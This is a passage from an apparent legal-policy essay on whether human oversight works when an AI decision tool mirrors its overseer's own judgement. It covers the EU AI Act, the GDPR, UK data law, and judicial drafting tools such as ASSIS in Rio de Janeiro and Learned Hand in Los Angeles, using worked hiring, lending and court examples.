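They suggest that lawmakers may have been willing to tolerate human error as long as it did not shift decisions to machines. If that was the reasoning, a mirroring advisor does not threaten what lawmakers cared about, because it leaves both the decision and the mistakes with the person.

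Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that deployers should share the provider's duty to address automation bias, because Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training. Article 14 addresses only the provider, which controls the design and the instructions. But workload, tiredness, training and accountability all affect automation bias, and the deployer has more control over them than the provider does.

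Enforcement would be hard whoever had the duty. A single decision rarely proves bias, and a court needs some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that promises its hiring tool will select every group at a rate at least 80% of that of the most-selected group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's target. But the overseer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has so far relied more on context than on such statistics. If the overseer approved the list, it would be hard to show that they were deferring to the tool. Courts would probably have to rely on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs of inattention.

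Finding the right answer is even harder for an employer than this example suggests, because it learns how the people it hired turned out but almost never how the people it rejected would have done.

### One recruiter and a copy of that recruiter

Suppose a recruiter at a logistics company has decided on 5,000 applications over three years. A vendor trains a screening tool on those decisions, and the company assigns the same recruiter to oversee it. The recruiter is diligent but distrusts any CV with a gap of more than a year, and the tool learns to mark such CVs down.

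For the next round of jobs, 400 people apply, and 80 of them have such a gap. The tool recommends interviewing 40% of the applicants without a gap and 10% of those with one, much as the recruiter would have done alone. If the applicants with gaps are as able as the rest, 32 of them should get an interview, but only eight will.

The first half of limb (a) is easy to satisfy, because the vendor can explain exactly how it trained the tool and the recruiter can understand the explanation. Spotting anomalies is harder, because an output seems anomalous when it surprises the overseer, and this tool's outputs seldom surprise the recruiter. The few that do may be the most useful. For example, the tool might also have learned that the recruiter likes forklift certificates, and so recommend someone who has one despite a two-year gap. The recruiter could well report this as a fault, and the vendor would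 then make the tool copy the recruiter more closely.

On limb (b), the recruiter has taken a course on automation bias and so forms a view of each CV before looking at the score. The score still matches, because the tool copied the recruiter's judgement. A warning about relying too much on the machine does not address the recruiter's overreliance on that judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to nudge overseers to overcorrect, for example by displaying doubts about the output. That wouldn't help here, because a recruiter who trusts the tool less falls back on the same judgement.

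Limb (b) can be read more broadly. It refers to "over-relying on the output", and a recruiter who becomes more confident because the tool agrees is giving the output more weight than it deserves. On that reading, the vendor should tell the recruiter that the tool's agreement is not a second opinion, which would take one sentence in the interface. But the Act puts "automation bias" in brackets after the phrase, and most vendors will probably write the usual warning about deferring to computers.

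Limb (c) is more promising. A score of 86 is an estimate of how likely this recruiter is to want to interview the applicant, though it looks like a measure of how well the applicant would do the job. An overseer who interpreted it correctly would know that a high score adds almost nothing to their own good opinion of an applicant. The vendor could label the column "similarity to your past choices" instead of "suitability", although this might make the product harder to sell.

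Under points (d) and (e), the recruiter can reverse any recommendation or switch the tool off, but has no reason to do either.

### Whom the oversight protects

The vendor and the company could therefore meet all five limbs and still turn away 24 able people. Whether that would satisfy Article 14 as a whole depends on the word "effectively" in its first paragraph. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effectiveness is the legal standard, so a provider cannot meet its duty with a notice that makes no difference. The same argument should apply to an overseer who cannot see the problem.

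The company has a reasonable defence. It may choose its staff by its own criteria, and a tool that copies its most experienced recruiter keeps the vendor's idea of a good employee out of the process. The copy also doesn't get tired, so it may treat similar applicants more consistently than the recruiter does. If the purpose of oversight is to keep people in charge, this arrangement meets it.

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that scholars often justify human oversight as a protection for human autonomy, whereas Article 14 refers only to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In hiring, the rights most obviously at risk belong to the applicants, and preserving the recruiter's freedom to choose does not protect them if the recruiter discriminates. The company's defence does seem right for preferences that affect nobody's rights, such as a liking for people who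 have worked night shifts.

Corrêa and colleagues also argue that overseers can make decisions fairer through empathy. Their example is a teacher who asks a struggling student what is wrong and learns about problems at home. A recruiter who phoned an applicant might learn that a gap in their work history was two years of caring for a parent. The recruiter has little reason to call if the tool's output already supports rejecting the applicant.

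The simplest remedy is for the company to assign oversight to a colleague whose decisions were not used in the training. Article 26 permits this, but nothing requires it.

Responsibility depends partly on who fitted the tool to the recruiter. A vendor that trains it before the sale is responsible for the training data. A company that uploads the recruiter's decisions itself may be making a "substantial modification", which would make it the provider, with all of a provider's duties. But changes that the vendor planned and documented in its original assessment do not count as substantial. A vendor that sells personal fitting would presumably plan for it, and would therefore remain responsible for versions it had never examined. If the company does become the provider, the Omnibus generally requires the original provider to tell it about known limitations and failure modes, which should include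 any tendency to copy one person's prejudices.

A recruiter accused of automation bias would have a strong defense in the 5,000 earlier decisions suggesting that the applicant would have been rejected anyway. The same decisions could weaken the defense in a discrimination case. As Corrêa and colleagues note, the Act does not directly regulate liability, so a rejected applicant would have to sue under other law, probably naming the company. In that lawsuit, it should make little difference whether the bias started with the recruiter or the software.

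### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) comes closer to requiring independence. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Correlated errors weaken a second person's check just as they weaken an advisor's. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both will confirm 1% of false matches when their errors are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Two officers' errors could easily be that correlated if they look at the same blurred photograph and the second knows that the first confirmed the match.

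The Act does little to prevent this. According to a recital, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The Act does not require the second person to work without seeing the first one's answer. The rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are probably the fields with the most use for the technology.

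Article 14(5) also concerns independence between two people and does not address the relationship between a person and their advisor. A second reviewer would still work well in the hiring example, although the law does not require one there. The recruiter and the tool have rejected 264 applicants. In an afternoon, a colleague could read 40 of those applications, picked at random, without seeing the scores. A colleague who shared the recruiter's standards but ignored career gaps would want to interview three or four of the 40 applicants, all of whom would have gaps.

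### Systems that keep learning

Under Article 15, if a system continues to learn after it is put on the market, the provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The Act calls these feedback loops.

The hiring tool would create a feedback loop if the vendor kept retraining it on the recruiter's latest decisions. The recruiter used to read every CV and interviewed 10% of applicants with employment gaps. Now the tool puts most of those applicants at the bottom of a ranked list, the recruiter reads only half of their CVs, and the share interviewed falls to 5%. The next version learns from the lower interview rate and ranks them lower still. The recruiter approves each decision, but the tool's output still shapes its future training data, so the rule should apply.

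The vendor could comply in more than one way. It could exclude from retraining every decision the recruiter made after seeing a score. That would stop the tool from drifting beyond the recruiter's original habits, but the tool would go on copying them. Or it could mix in decisions other recruiters had made without the tool, which would make the tool mirror the recruiter less. Article 15 does not require one over the other, and it does not cover a tool that stops learning once sold. Such a tool would preserve the recruiter's distrust of career gaps exactly as the vendor first recorded it.

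### Would bias tests or logs find it?

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. This examination might reveal the recruiter's habit if more women than men have career gaps, depending on how large the difference is.

| Women with a gap | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Women's rate as a share of men's |
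|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 74 (37%) | 62 (31%) | 84% |
| 80 | 74 (37%) | 56 (28%) | 76% |

Under the 80% threshold from Laux and Ruschemeier's example, the tool passes in the first row and fails in the second, although it treats career gaps the same way in both. Bias testing detects a mirrored prejudice when the prejudice harms a group the test covers. If the recruiter disliked people who had worked for a particular competitor, instead of people with career gaps, a test by sex, age or ethnicity might find nothing.

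The company could run its own tests, and the Act requires no special permission to compare men with women. If many of the gaps were due to illness, health data would matter too. Article 4a, added by the Omnibus, lets deployers use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for bias.

Article 10 also requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. One recruiter's choices are a poor sample for a tool meant to find suitable warehouse managers, but ideal for a tool meant to predict what that recruiter would choose. A vendor could therefore strengthen its position by describing the product as a mirror of the recruiter, which would at least help the overseer with limb (c).

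Record-keeping might do more than bias testing if the logs showed what the recruiter thought before seeing the tool's score. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These logs could show the tool's scores and when the recruiter opened each file. But they need not include the recruiter's initial opinion, and without it a reviewer cannot tell agreement from deference. Since this recruiter reads every CV with care, the time stamps would suggest careful review in either case.

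The provider's technical documentation is a better place to look, because it has to describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. An inspector could learn from it that one person supplied every example, but would then need to compare that person with the overseer the company appointed. A vendor could measure the effect by training a second version on another recruiter's decisions and running both on the same 400 applications. The Act does not specifically require this test, but it would show how much an applicant's chances depended on whose habits the tool had learned.

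### Guidelines and standards

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment in May and not yet final, cover which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect a system's classification because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* applies this to hiring, where a manager's approval of the final choice does not lower the risk level of a tool that ranks job applications.

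The drafts treat a system as high-risk if it materially influences a decision about someone. A tool that ranks job candidates is meant to influence who gets an interview, however closely it matches the recruiter using it. The vendor of a mirroring tool therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by arguing that the tool influences nothing because it recommends only what the recruiter would have done.

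Article 6(3) exempts some tools that pose no significant risk, including software that detects a person's decision-making patterns, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. A recital gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. This is a fairly benign use of mirroring, because the teacher has already graded the work and knows that the comparison is with their own past grading. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that people may over-rely even on tools that only support a decision, and that providers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify for the exemption. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the exemption is unavailable for systems that profile people, so the hiring tool would not qualify.

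The same firm reports that general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, can be high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. If a recruiter asks a sycophantic chatbot whether an applicant "seems a bit weak", it may mirror the recruiter's opinion even though no one trained it to, and the provider may have to give that recruiter everything Article 14 requires.

The Commission is leaving the content of the high-risk requirements to separate guidelines, which under the Omnibus must cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well as Article 14. These guidelines would be a natural place to clarify whether a person may oversee a tool trained on their own decisions.

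Technical standards could go further, because once the EU publishes a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law (Data Protection Report, 2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, was published there in October. None on human oversight appears to have been published there yet.

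Laux and Ruschemeier want the oversight standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, not only to automation bias. Such a clause would also cover confirmation bias, which would make the experiments on agreeable chatbots relevant. They concede that industry may capture the standard-writing process, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it has. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the AI standards are developed. Without a standard, Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat limb (b) as a duty to notify. The recruiter would then get a paragraph in the manual warning against relying too much on the system.

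## Meaningful human involvement under the GDPR and UK data law

The AI Act's oversight rules will not apply to credit-scoring and hiring tools until December 2027, but European data protection law already restricts their use. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by software alone. A lender or employer can stay outside the article by having a person take part in each decision, so whether the article applies depends on what counts as taking part.

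### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is called the controller. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

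The main guidance on the word "solely" is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection regulators. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the human's part must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that an organisation cannot avoid the article by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

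The largest fine under Article 22 does not clarify how much a reviewer must do. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, received the drivers' complaint and cooperated with the Dutch investigation. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

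Article 22 does not require the software to be independent of the person who reviews its output. A loan officer who reads every file and can approve or refuse the loan probably provides meaningful human involvement, even if a vendor trained the software on that officer's past decisions. If so, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to a human review, because a human has already made the decision.

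The Dutch regulator's 2025 guidance comes closer to requiring some independence from the algorithm. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. That could mean phoning an applicant about a missed payment, but an officer who already agrees with the tool has little reason to call.

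The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in the data protection half of its Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise text among member states then omitted the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In October, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described the original article as the law.

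### A score can be a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose how it had weighted her data. It added that its customers made the decisions.

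The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If it had ruled otherwise, the agency could have called the score preparation and would not have had to explain it to the applicant, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That is good evidence of influence when the score comes from an agency that predicts repayment, but much weaker evidence when the score predicts what the bank's own loan officer would do. The officer would then refuse almost all applicants with low scores, even if the officer decided before seeing the scores.

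A vendor of such scores could therefore argue that the officer agrees with them without drawing on them. A vendor whose customer followed every score blindly could make the same argument, and the refusal figures would look the same in both cases. The Court did not need to distinguish influence from agreement, but a later court faced with a mirroring tool probably would need to.

A later ruling may help applicants discover that a tool mirrors the decision-maker. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the Court required controllers to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and to submit any trade secret claim to a regulator or court. For a tool fitted to one loan officer, a truthful explanation would arguably include the fact that the score predicts that officer's decision, which would be more useful to an applicant than a list of weights.

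### The UK test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or behaviour. A tool modelled on a loan officer arguably profiles two people, because it predicts the officer's behaviour as well as assessing the applicant. The Act has no provision on whether the tool mirrors the views of the person using it.

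The Act permits most significant automated decisions if the controller offers safeguards, but it places tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

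Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess every decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to alter the outcome and enough training to understand the system. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

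Designing or building the system does not count as involvement either, because it happens long before anyone decides a particular case. In the ICO's view, a loan officer whose preferences are in the software has not taken part in the decisions it makes. Annett and Giordano take the opposite view, that a commander can exercise authority by encoding intent in advance, although the ICO's guidance covers civilian organisations.

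A careful officer using a mirroring tool could meet all of these criteria. The guidance is not final. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

British intelligence services have a much easier test to meet. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity and never used it, with or without a mirroring tool.

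### Thirty-six overrides in 1,000 loan cases

Regulators need evidence that a reviewer did more than click "approve", and the override rate is an obvious source. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO's view was that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because routine agreement can have several causes. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes advisers who had authority to override a system's classifications but often could not do so because of heavy workloads, poor training and organisational pressure.

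Suppose an investigator finds that a loan officer overrode a tool in 36 of 1,000 cases. The officer and the tool are each wrong 10% of the time by the lender's own criteria. Two quite different officers could have produced those 36 overrides.

The first officer reads all 1,000 files and always follows their own judgement. The tool mirrors this officer, and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the officer's. As in the earlier worked example, the two disagree on 3.6% of cases, so the officer overrides the tool 36 times.

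The second officer has a tool whose errors are independent of the officer's own, but properly reads only 200 files, picked at random, and approves the tool's answer on the other 800. With these error rates, the officer and the tool disagree on 18% of the files the officer reads, which also gives 36 overrides.

| | Careful officer, mirroring tool | Careless officer, independent tool |
|---|---|---|
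| Overrides | 36 | 36 |
| Overrides that correct the tool | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong final decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Files the officer reads | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reading time at ten minutes a file | 167 hours | 33 hours |
| Disagreements if the officer must read and answer every file first | 36 | 180 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 45 | 9 |

An investigator using only the first three rows could not tell the officers apart, even if they knew the right answer in every case. Half of each officer's overrides are mistakes, and both lenders end up with 100 wrong decisions.

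Under the ICO's case-by-case approach, the careless officer's 800 unread decisions are solely automated, so those applicants can ask for a human review. The careful officer's applicants cannot, even though that officer and the tool together are no more accurate.

### What would separate the two officers

The simplest evidence of meaningful involvement is the time an officer spends on each file. An officer who approves 800 applications in an hour has not read them. Time stamps work best for exposing such extreme cases, because experienced officers can legitimately work quickly and a file can be open without anyone reading it.

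Recording a decision before the tool shows its answer gives better evidence. The careful officer's first answers would still differ from the tool's in only 36 cases. If the careless officer had to read every file and commit to an answer, disagreements with the tool would rise from 36 to 180. Experiments suggest that people who decide before seeing advice may still change their minds afterwards, but the record would show when they did.

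The lender can also plant errors by adding invented applications with an obviously wrong recommendation, such as a loan to someone with no income. In the table, officers catch 90% of the planted errors in the files they read. The careful officer reads all 50 and catches 45, while the careless one reads only ten and catches nine. If the lender plants errors in real applications instead, it has to correct them before they affect the applicants.

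Obvious errors test attention, so the careful officer would catch them but still miss the errors they share with the tool. If both wrongly treat freelance income as unreliable, the lender would need to plant a sound application from a freelancer to detect the shared error. Someone without that bias would have to write the application.

A second reviewer finds shared errors more directly. In each example, the officer and the tool agree in 964 cases, and both are wrong in 82 of them. Suppose a colleague is also wrong 10% of the time, independently of the officer and the tool, and reads 100 of those 964 cases without seeing the earlier answers. The colleague would disagree with the earlier answer in about 17 cases and be right in about eight of those.

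These numbers are the same for both officers, so the second review does not show which one was careless. It shows that the process is missing errors, which the other checks might not show when the officer is careful. A lender that wants to know whether its officer is thinking and whether that thinking protects applicants needs both evidence of attention and a second reviewer.

### When the reviewer is the person the tool copied

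The safeguards matter most when a lender lets the tool decide alone and a rejected applicant contests the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends that a suitably qualified person review the decision, with access to all the data the system used and any new evidence from the applicant. Neither this draft nor the Act requires the reviewer to be someone other than the person whose decisions trained the tool.

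Suppose 100 people contest refusals that were wrong, with the same error rates and correlations as before. If nobody supplies new evidence, the officer the tool was fitted to will repeat 82 of the errors and correct 18. An equally accurate colleague with independent errors will correct 90, which is 72 more. The colleague would also overturn about 10% of the refusals that were right, compared with 2% for the officer, and that is a real cost to the lender.

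New evidence can make up some of the difference. If an applicant shows that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake, an officer who would have refused on the original file may agree to lend. But applicants can only answer objections they know about. The ICO wants them to be told which factors contributed to the decision and whether it involved profiling. Its draft does not ask the lender to disclose whose past decisions the tool was trained on, so an applicant may not know that they were the reviewer's own.

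The Act lets UK law enforcement bodies skip the usual safeguards, including the chance to respond, for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The affected person may not know about the decision and so may be unable to add evidence. If the tool was fitted to the same officer who reconsiders the decision, very little could change the result.

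A lender still has reasons to use the fitted officer as the reviewer. That officer knows the lending policy and can spot cases in which the tool has copied their judgment badly. A lender may also choose how much risk to accept, and applicants have no general right to a reviewer who would accept more. These reasons better support a review meant to keep lending consistent than one meant to give the applicant a fair chance of correcting a mistake.

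The officer's agreement can also hide the tool's faults from the lender. The ICO advises organisations to monitor these reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a problem with the system. In the example, the fitted officer reverses 18% of the wrong refusals and the independent colleague reverses 90%. A manager who saw only the fitted officer's figures would probably conclude that the tool was working well.

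The lender remains answerable in either case because the safeguards bind the lender, as controller, and not the officer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. An applicant refused again by the officer with the fitted advisor can still complain to the regulator, but the lender will have a human review on file that supports the original refusal.

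A lender could avoid most of this by sending contested cases to a colleague whose decisions were not in the training data. British ministers could require that without a new Act, because they can add requirements for human intervention through regulations that Parliament approves.

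## Judges whose drafting tools learn from their own rulings

Courts have less freedom than lenders to choose who reviews a contested decision. The losing side can usually appeal to judges who took no part in the first decision, and the first judge has to give written reasons that those judges can read. Both safeguards long predate AI, but they now have to work for rulings that software drafted by following the same judge's earlier ones.

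The clearest example is ASSIS, an assistant built by the state court of Rio de Janeiro (TJRJ). AI is already common in Brazilian courts. *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), a survey by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, found 157 AI projects in 43 of them.

### From an old ruling to a new draft

Thomaz Soriano, who advises the court on AI, presented ASSIS to its AI committee in August 2024. According to the meeting record, TJRJ's *Ata de Reunião Nº 01/2024* (2024), he promised drafts that fit each judge's "decision profile" and take minutes instead of hours. The court planned a pilot in 54 small-claims courts, at an estimated six reais (about one US dollar) per case. At the time, the software ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

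Other courts can now use ASSIS through a national portal. According to TJRJ's *Manual do Usuário Inteligência Artificial ASSIS* (2026), a judge first uploads past rulings to a personal portfolio, up to 20 at a time, and labels them by type, area of law and main subject. The portfolio belongs to the judge's account, not the court office, so a successor in the same courtroom does not inherit it.

To draft a new ruling, the judge enters a case number, and ASSIS collects the documents in the case file. The judge can then write a request from scratch or start from a ruling in the portfolio. ASSIS may suggest up to three rulings from similar cases that contain relevant decisions, and the judge can search for others by keyword. If the judge picks one, ASSIS replicates that ruling's "writing style, context and decisions" in the new draft.

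This looks more like retrieval than retraining. The language model seems to receive the old ruling as an example to follow, although an earlier guide, TJRJ's *Guia Rápido do Usuário Inteligência Artificial ASSIS*, says the portfolio helps the assistant "learn" patterns. If it is only retrieval, a judge can remove a ruling's bad influence by deleting its file, which is much easier than retraining a model.

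### When the judge fixes the outcome

The rulings ASSIS drafts have three main parts: a report on the case, the reasoning, and an operative part stating who must do or pay what. Soriano told the committee that ASSIS would never judge a case and would write the operative part only after the judge had decided which view to adopt. But he also said it would help judges establish the facts and form a reasoned view, which is a larger role than writing up a decision the judge has already made.

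The 2026 manual keeps the rule about the operative part and requires the judge to state the result of every claim. In its sample instruction, the judge tells ASSIS to work from the report and reasoning it has already generated, grant the claim in part, and award R$10,000. A judge who follows this example reads the draft reasoning before telling the software who wins.

The tool bases its draft reasoning on an old ruling that the judge picks. If that ruling refused compensation, the judge will probably get several pages of good reasons for refusing it again, and would have to rewrite them to decide the other way. In practice, a busy judge may choose the outcome when choosing the old ruling, before studying the new case closely.

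Judges can avoid this by deciding first and then looking for an old ruling that fits. An auditor might be able to check whether they did, because the court's IT secretary, Daniel de Lima Haab, told the committee in September 2024 that ASSIS stores the judges' prompts. The prompts would show whether a judge stated a result before or after asking for the reasoning.

### Low risk or high risk?

At that September meeting, the committee discussed how national rules, then in draft, would classify ASSIS. The minutes, TJRJ's *Ata de Reunião Nº 02/2024* (2024), report that Judge Criscia Curty de Freitas Lopes, who represented the state's association of judges, considered it low-risk. She relied on a category for texts that help a judge prepare a ruling, as long as the judge supervises the work, settles the final version and decides the merits. Haab also thought ASSIS fitted this category, but warned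 that a broad reading could put it in a high-risk category, which covers software that draws conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, including the size of damages.

High-risk tools need more safeguards, including representative training data where technically possible. One judge's rulings are hardly representative. Haab answered that the drafts respect the constitutional values of equality and justice, but an audit would have to establish this. The committee ordered an impact assessment within ten days.

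The CNJ adopted the final rules in March 2025 as *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The rules borrow the idea of risk tiers from the EU's AI Act and keep both disputed categories. However, to count as low-risk, a drafting tool must now also work from the judge's instructions, especially on the merits.

The operative part meets this condition because the judge dictates the result. The reasoning meets it less clearly, since a judge can press the button that writes it without having said who should win. Defenders of ASSIS could reply that choosing a model ruling is an instruction. They could also cite another low-risk category, which covers tasks that only prepare for a high-risk task.

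The answer could decide whether courts may use ASSIS in its present form. The resolution bans private or external language models from high-risk uses, and in 2024 ASSIS relied on Microsoft components that the court could not fully inspect. It is debatable whether a tool counts as "external" if the court runs it but a company supplies the model.

### What the resolution requires of the judge

Under either label, the resolution allows AI only as an aid. A judge must guide, interpret, check and review the AI's work, and must be able to change anything it produces. The software should give the judge access to the premises and method behind a draft. Under the resolution, judges who subscribe to a tool themselves remain fully responsible for their decisions and the information in them.

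TJRJ's *Ata de Reunião N. 01/2025* (2025) reports that a senior judge, Marcos André Chut, worried that indiscriminate use of AI could make judges liable later. The committee refused a request to give judges in the courts for children, young people and the elderly access to ASSIS without the training course.

Under the resolution, the software may never restrict or replace the judge's authority, but it does not have to be independent of the judge. A tool that repeats the judge's own rulings leaves that authority fully intact.

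The judges on the committee worried about being profiled. Lopes raised the issue at both 2024 meetings, and Haab confirmed that someone could work out from a judge's prompts how that judge builds a decision. The final resolution restricts what vendors may do with judges' data, including anything inferred from it. This protects judges from outsiders who might want to predict their rulings, but it doesn't protect a litigant whose judge relies on much the same profile to write the next ruling.

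Litigants may not learn that a judge used AI, because the judge decides whether the ruling mentions it. The court's system must still log the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

### Learned Hand in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a similar tool in February 2026. Its maker, Learned Hand, uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the contract is worth about $314,000. Six judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings, provisional decisions that California judges can show both sides before a hearing.

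Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* quotes the Los Angeles Times as reporting that the tool can "use samples of a jurist's writing style to help reach conclusions". The phrase is odd because a writing style should not help anyone reach a conclusion. It may be loose wording, or it could mean that the samples influence more than style.

Judges must review and edit the drafts, and the court's chief spokesman said that the assistance "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role in decision-making". Learned Hand also promises links from each output to the case file and several rounds of verification. The links let a judge check that a draft describes the evidence correctly, but they don't show whether it follows the judge's habits.

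It is unclear how far the tool has affected real cases. In March, KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) described judges as already using it to draft tentative rulings. A court spokesperson later told CalMatters that the tests use only motions that judges have already decided, although the contract allows use in live cases. The spokesperson added that the court was "several months, if not years" from adopting this type of tool.

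Testing the tool on old motions is safer for litigants and lets the court compare each draft with the actual ruling. But if the tool has samples of writing by the judge who made that ruling, a close match may show only that it predicts the judge well. The court would need other judges to assess the drafts without knowing whose samples the tool had used.

The court's policy requires disclosure only when AI wrote the entire document. On a literal reading, a judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI draft would not have to disclose the use of AI.

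The contract also includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. The criminal uses could include motions to exclude evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. The court says it will evaluate the tool every quarter but has not explained in detail how it would decide whether to expand the tool's use.

### Can a tool copy style without substance?

Few people would object to software that copied only a judge's style, because a litigant loses nothing if the draft keeps the judge's short sentences. Resolution 615 classifies polishing or formatting work that a person has already done as low-risk, as long as the result does not materially change.

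At the August 2024 meeting, Judge Rodrigo Moreira Alves described the portfolio roughly as a way to fit the structure of the text to the judge's writing style. The 2026 manual shows that ASSIS goes further, since it lists the old ruling's decisions among the things the draft replicates.

A judge's writing style is hard to separate from legal substance because legal phrases often contain legal rules. A judge may like to write that "the claimant has shown no more than ordinary inconvenience". That sentence makes the claimant prove the harm and sets a minimum level of harm for compensation, so software that reuses it also reuses both rules.

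A developer could separate them better in two stages. In the first, a model without access to the portfolio would set out the relevant law and the evidence on each side, and the judge would decide. In the second, another model would put the decision into the judge's usual style, and a program would check that no amount, finding or citation had changed. This would probably work well for figures and citations, but less well for matters of degree, such as whether a delay was "serious", because a small change in wording can change the meaning.

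A court could test an existing tool the way a vendor could test the hiring tool, by giving it the same invented case with each of ten judges' portfolios. If the drafts apply different rules or reach different results, the tool is copying the substance of the judges' rulings.

### A judge who gets refunds wrong

Suppose the law entitles customers to double their money back after a wrongful charge, unless the company proves an honest mistake. A small-claims judge has applied this rule backwards for years, making customers prove that the company acted in bad faith. Few can, so the judge usually orders an ordinary refund. The judge uploads 20 of these rulings to a tool that works like ASSIS.

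A phone company then charges a customer R$2,000 for a service she never ordered, and gives the court no explanation. She should get R$4,000. The tool suggests three similar rulings, all with the same mistake, and the judge selects one. The draft reasoning describes her bills accurately, links to each, and concludes that she has not proved bad faith. The judge checks the links and tells the tool to draft an order for a refund of R$2,000.

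The judge has reviewed the draft and personally decided the outcome, as the resolution requires, but the customer is still R$2,000 short. The manual's advice to upload rulings that match current law would not have helped, because the judge believes the uploaded rulings already do.

The judge would probably have made the same mistake without the software. But a judge who writes each ruling from scratch may occasionally look up the statute again, and the tool removes many of those occasions. It also speeds up the work. If the judge now decides 600 such cases a year instead of 400, the customers' total losses rise from R$800,000 to R$1.2 million, though another 200 customers also get at least an ordinary refund sooner.

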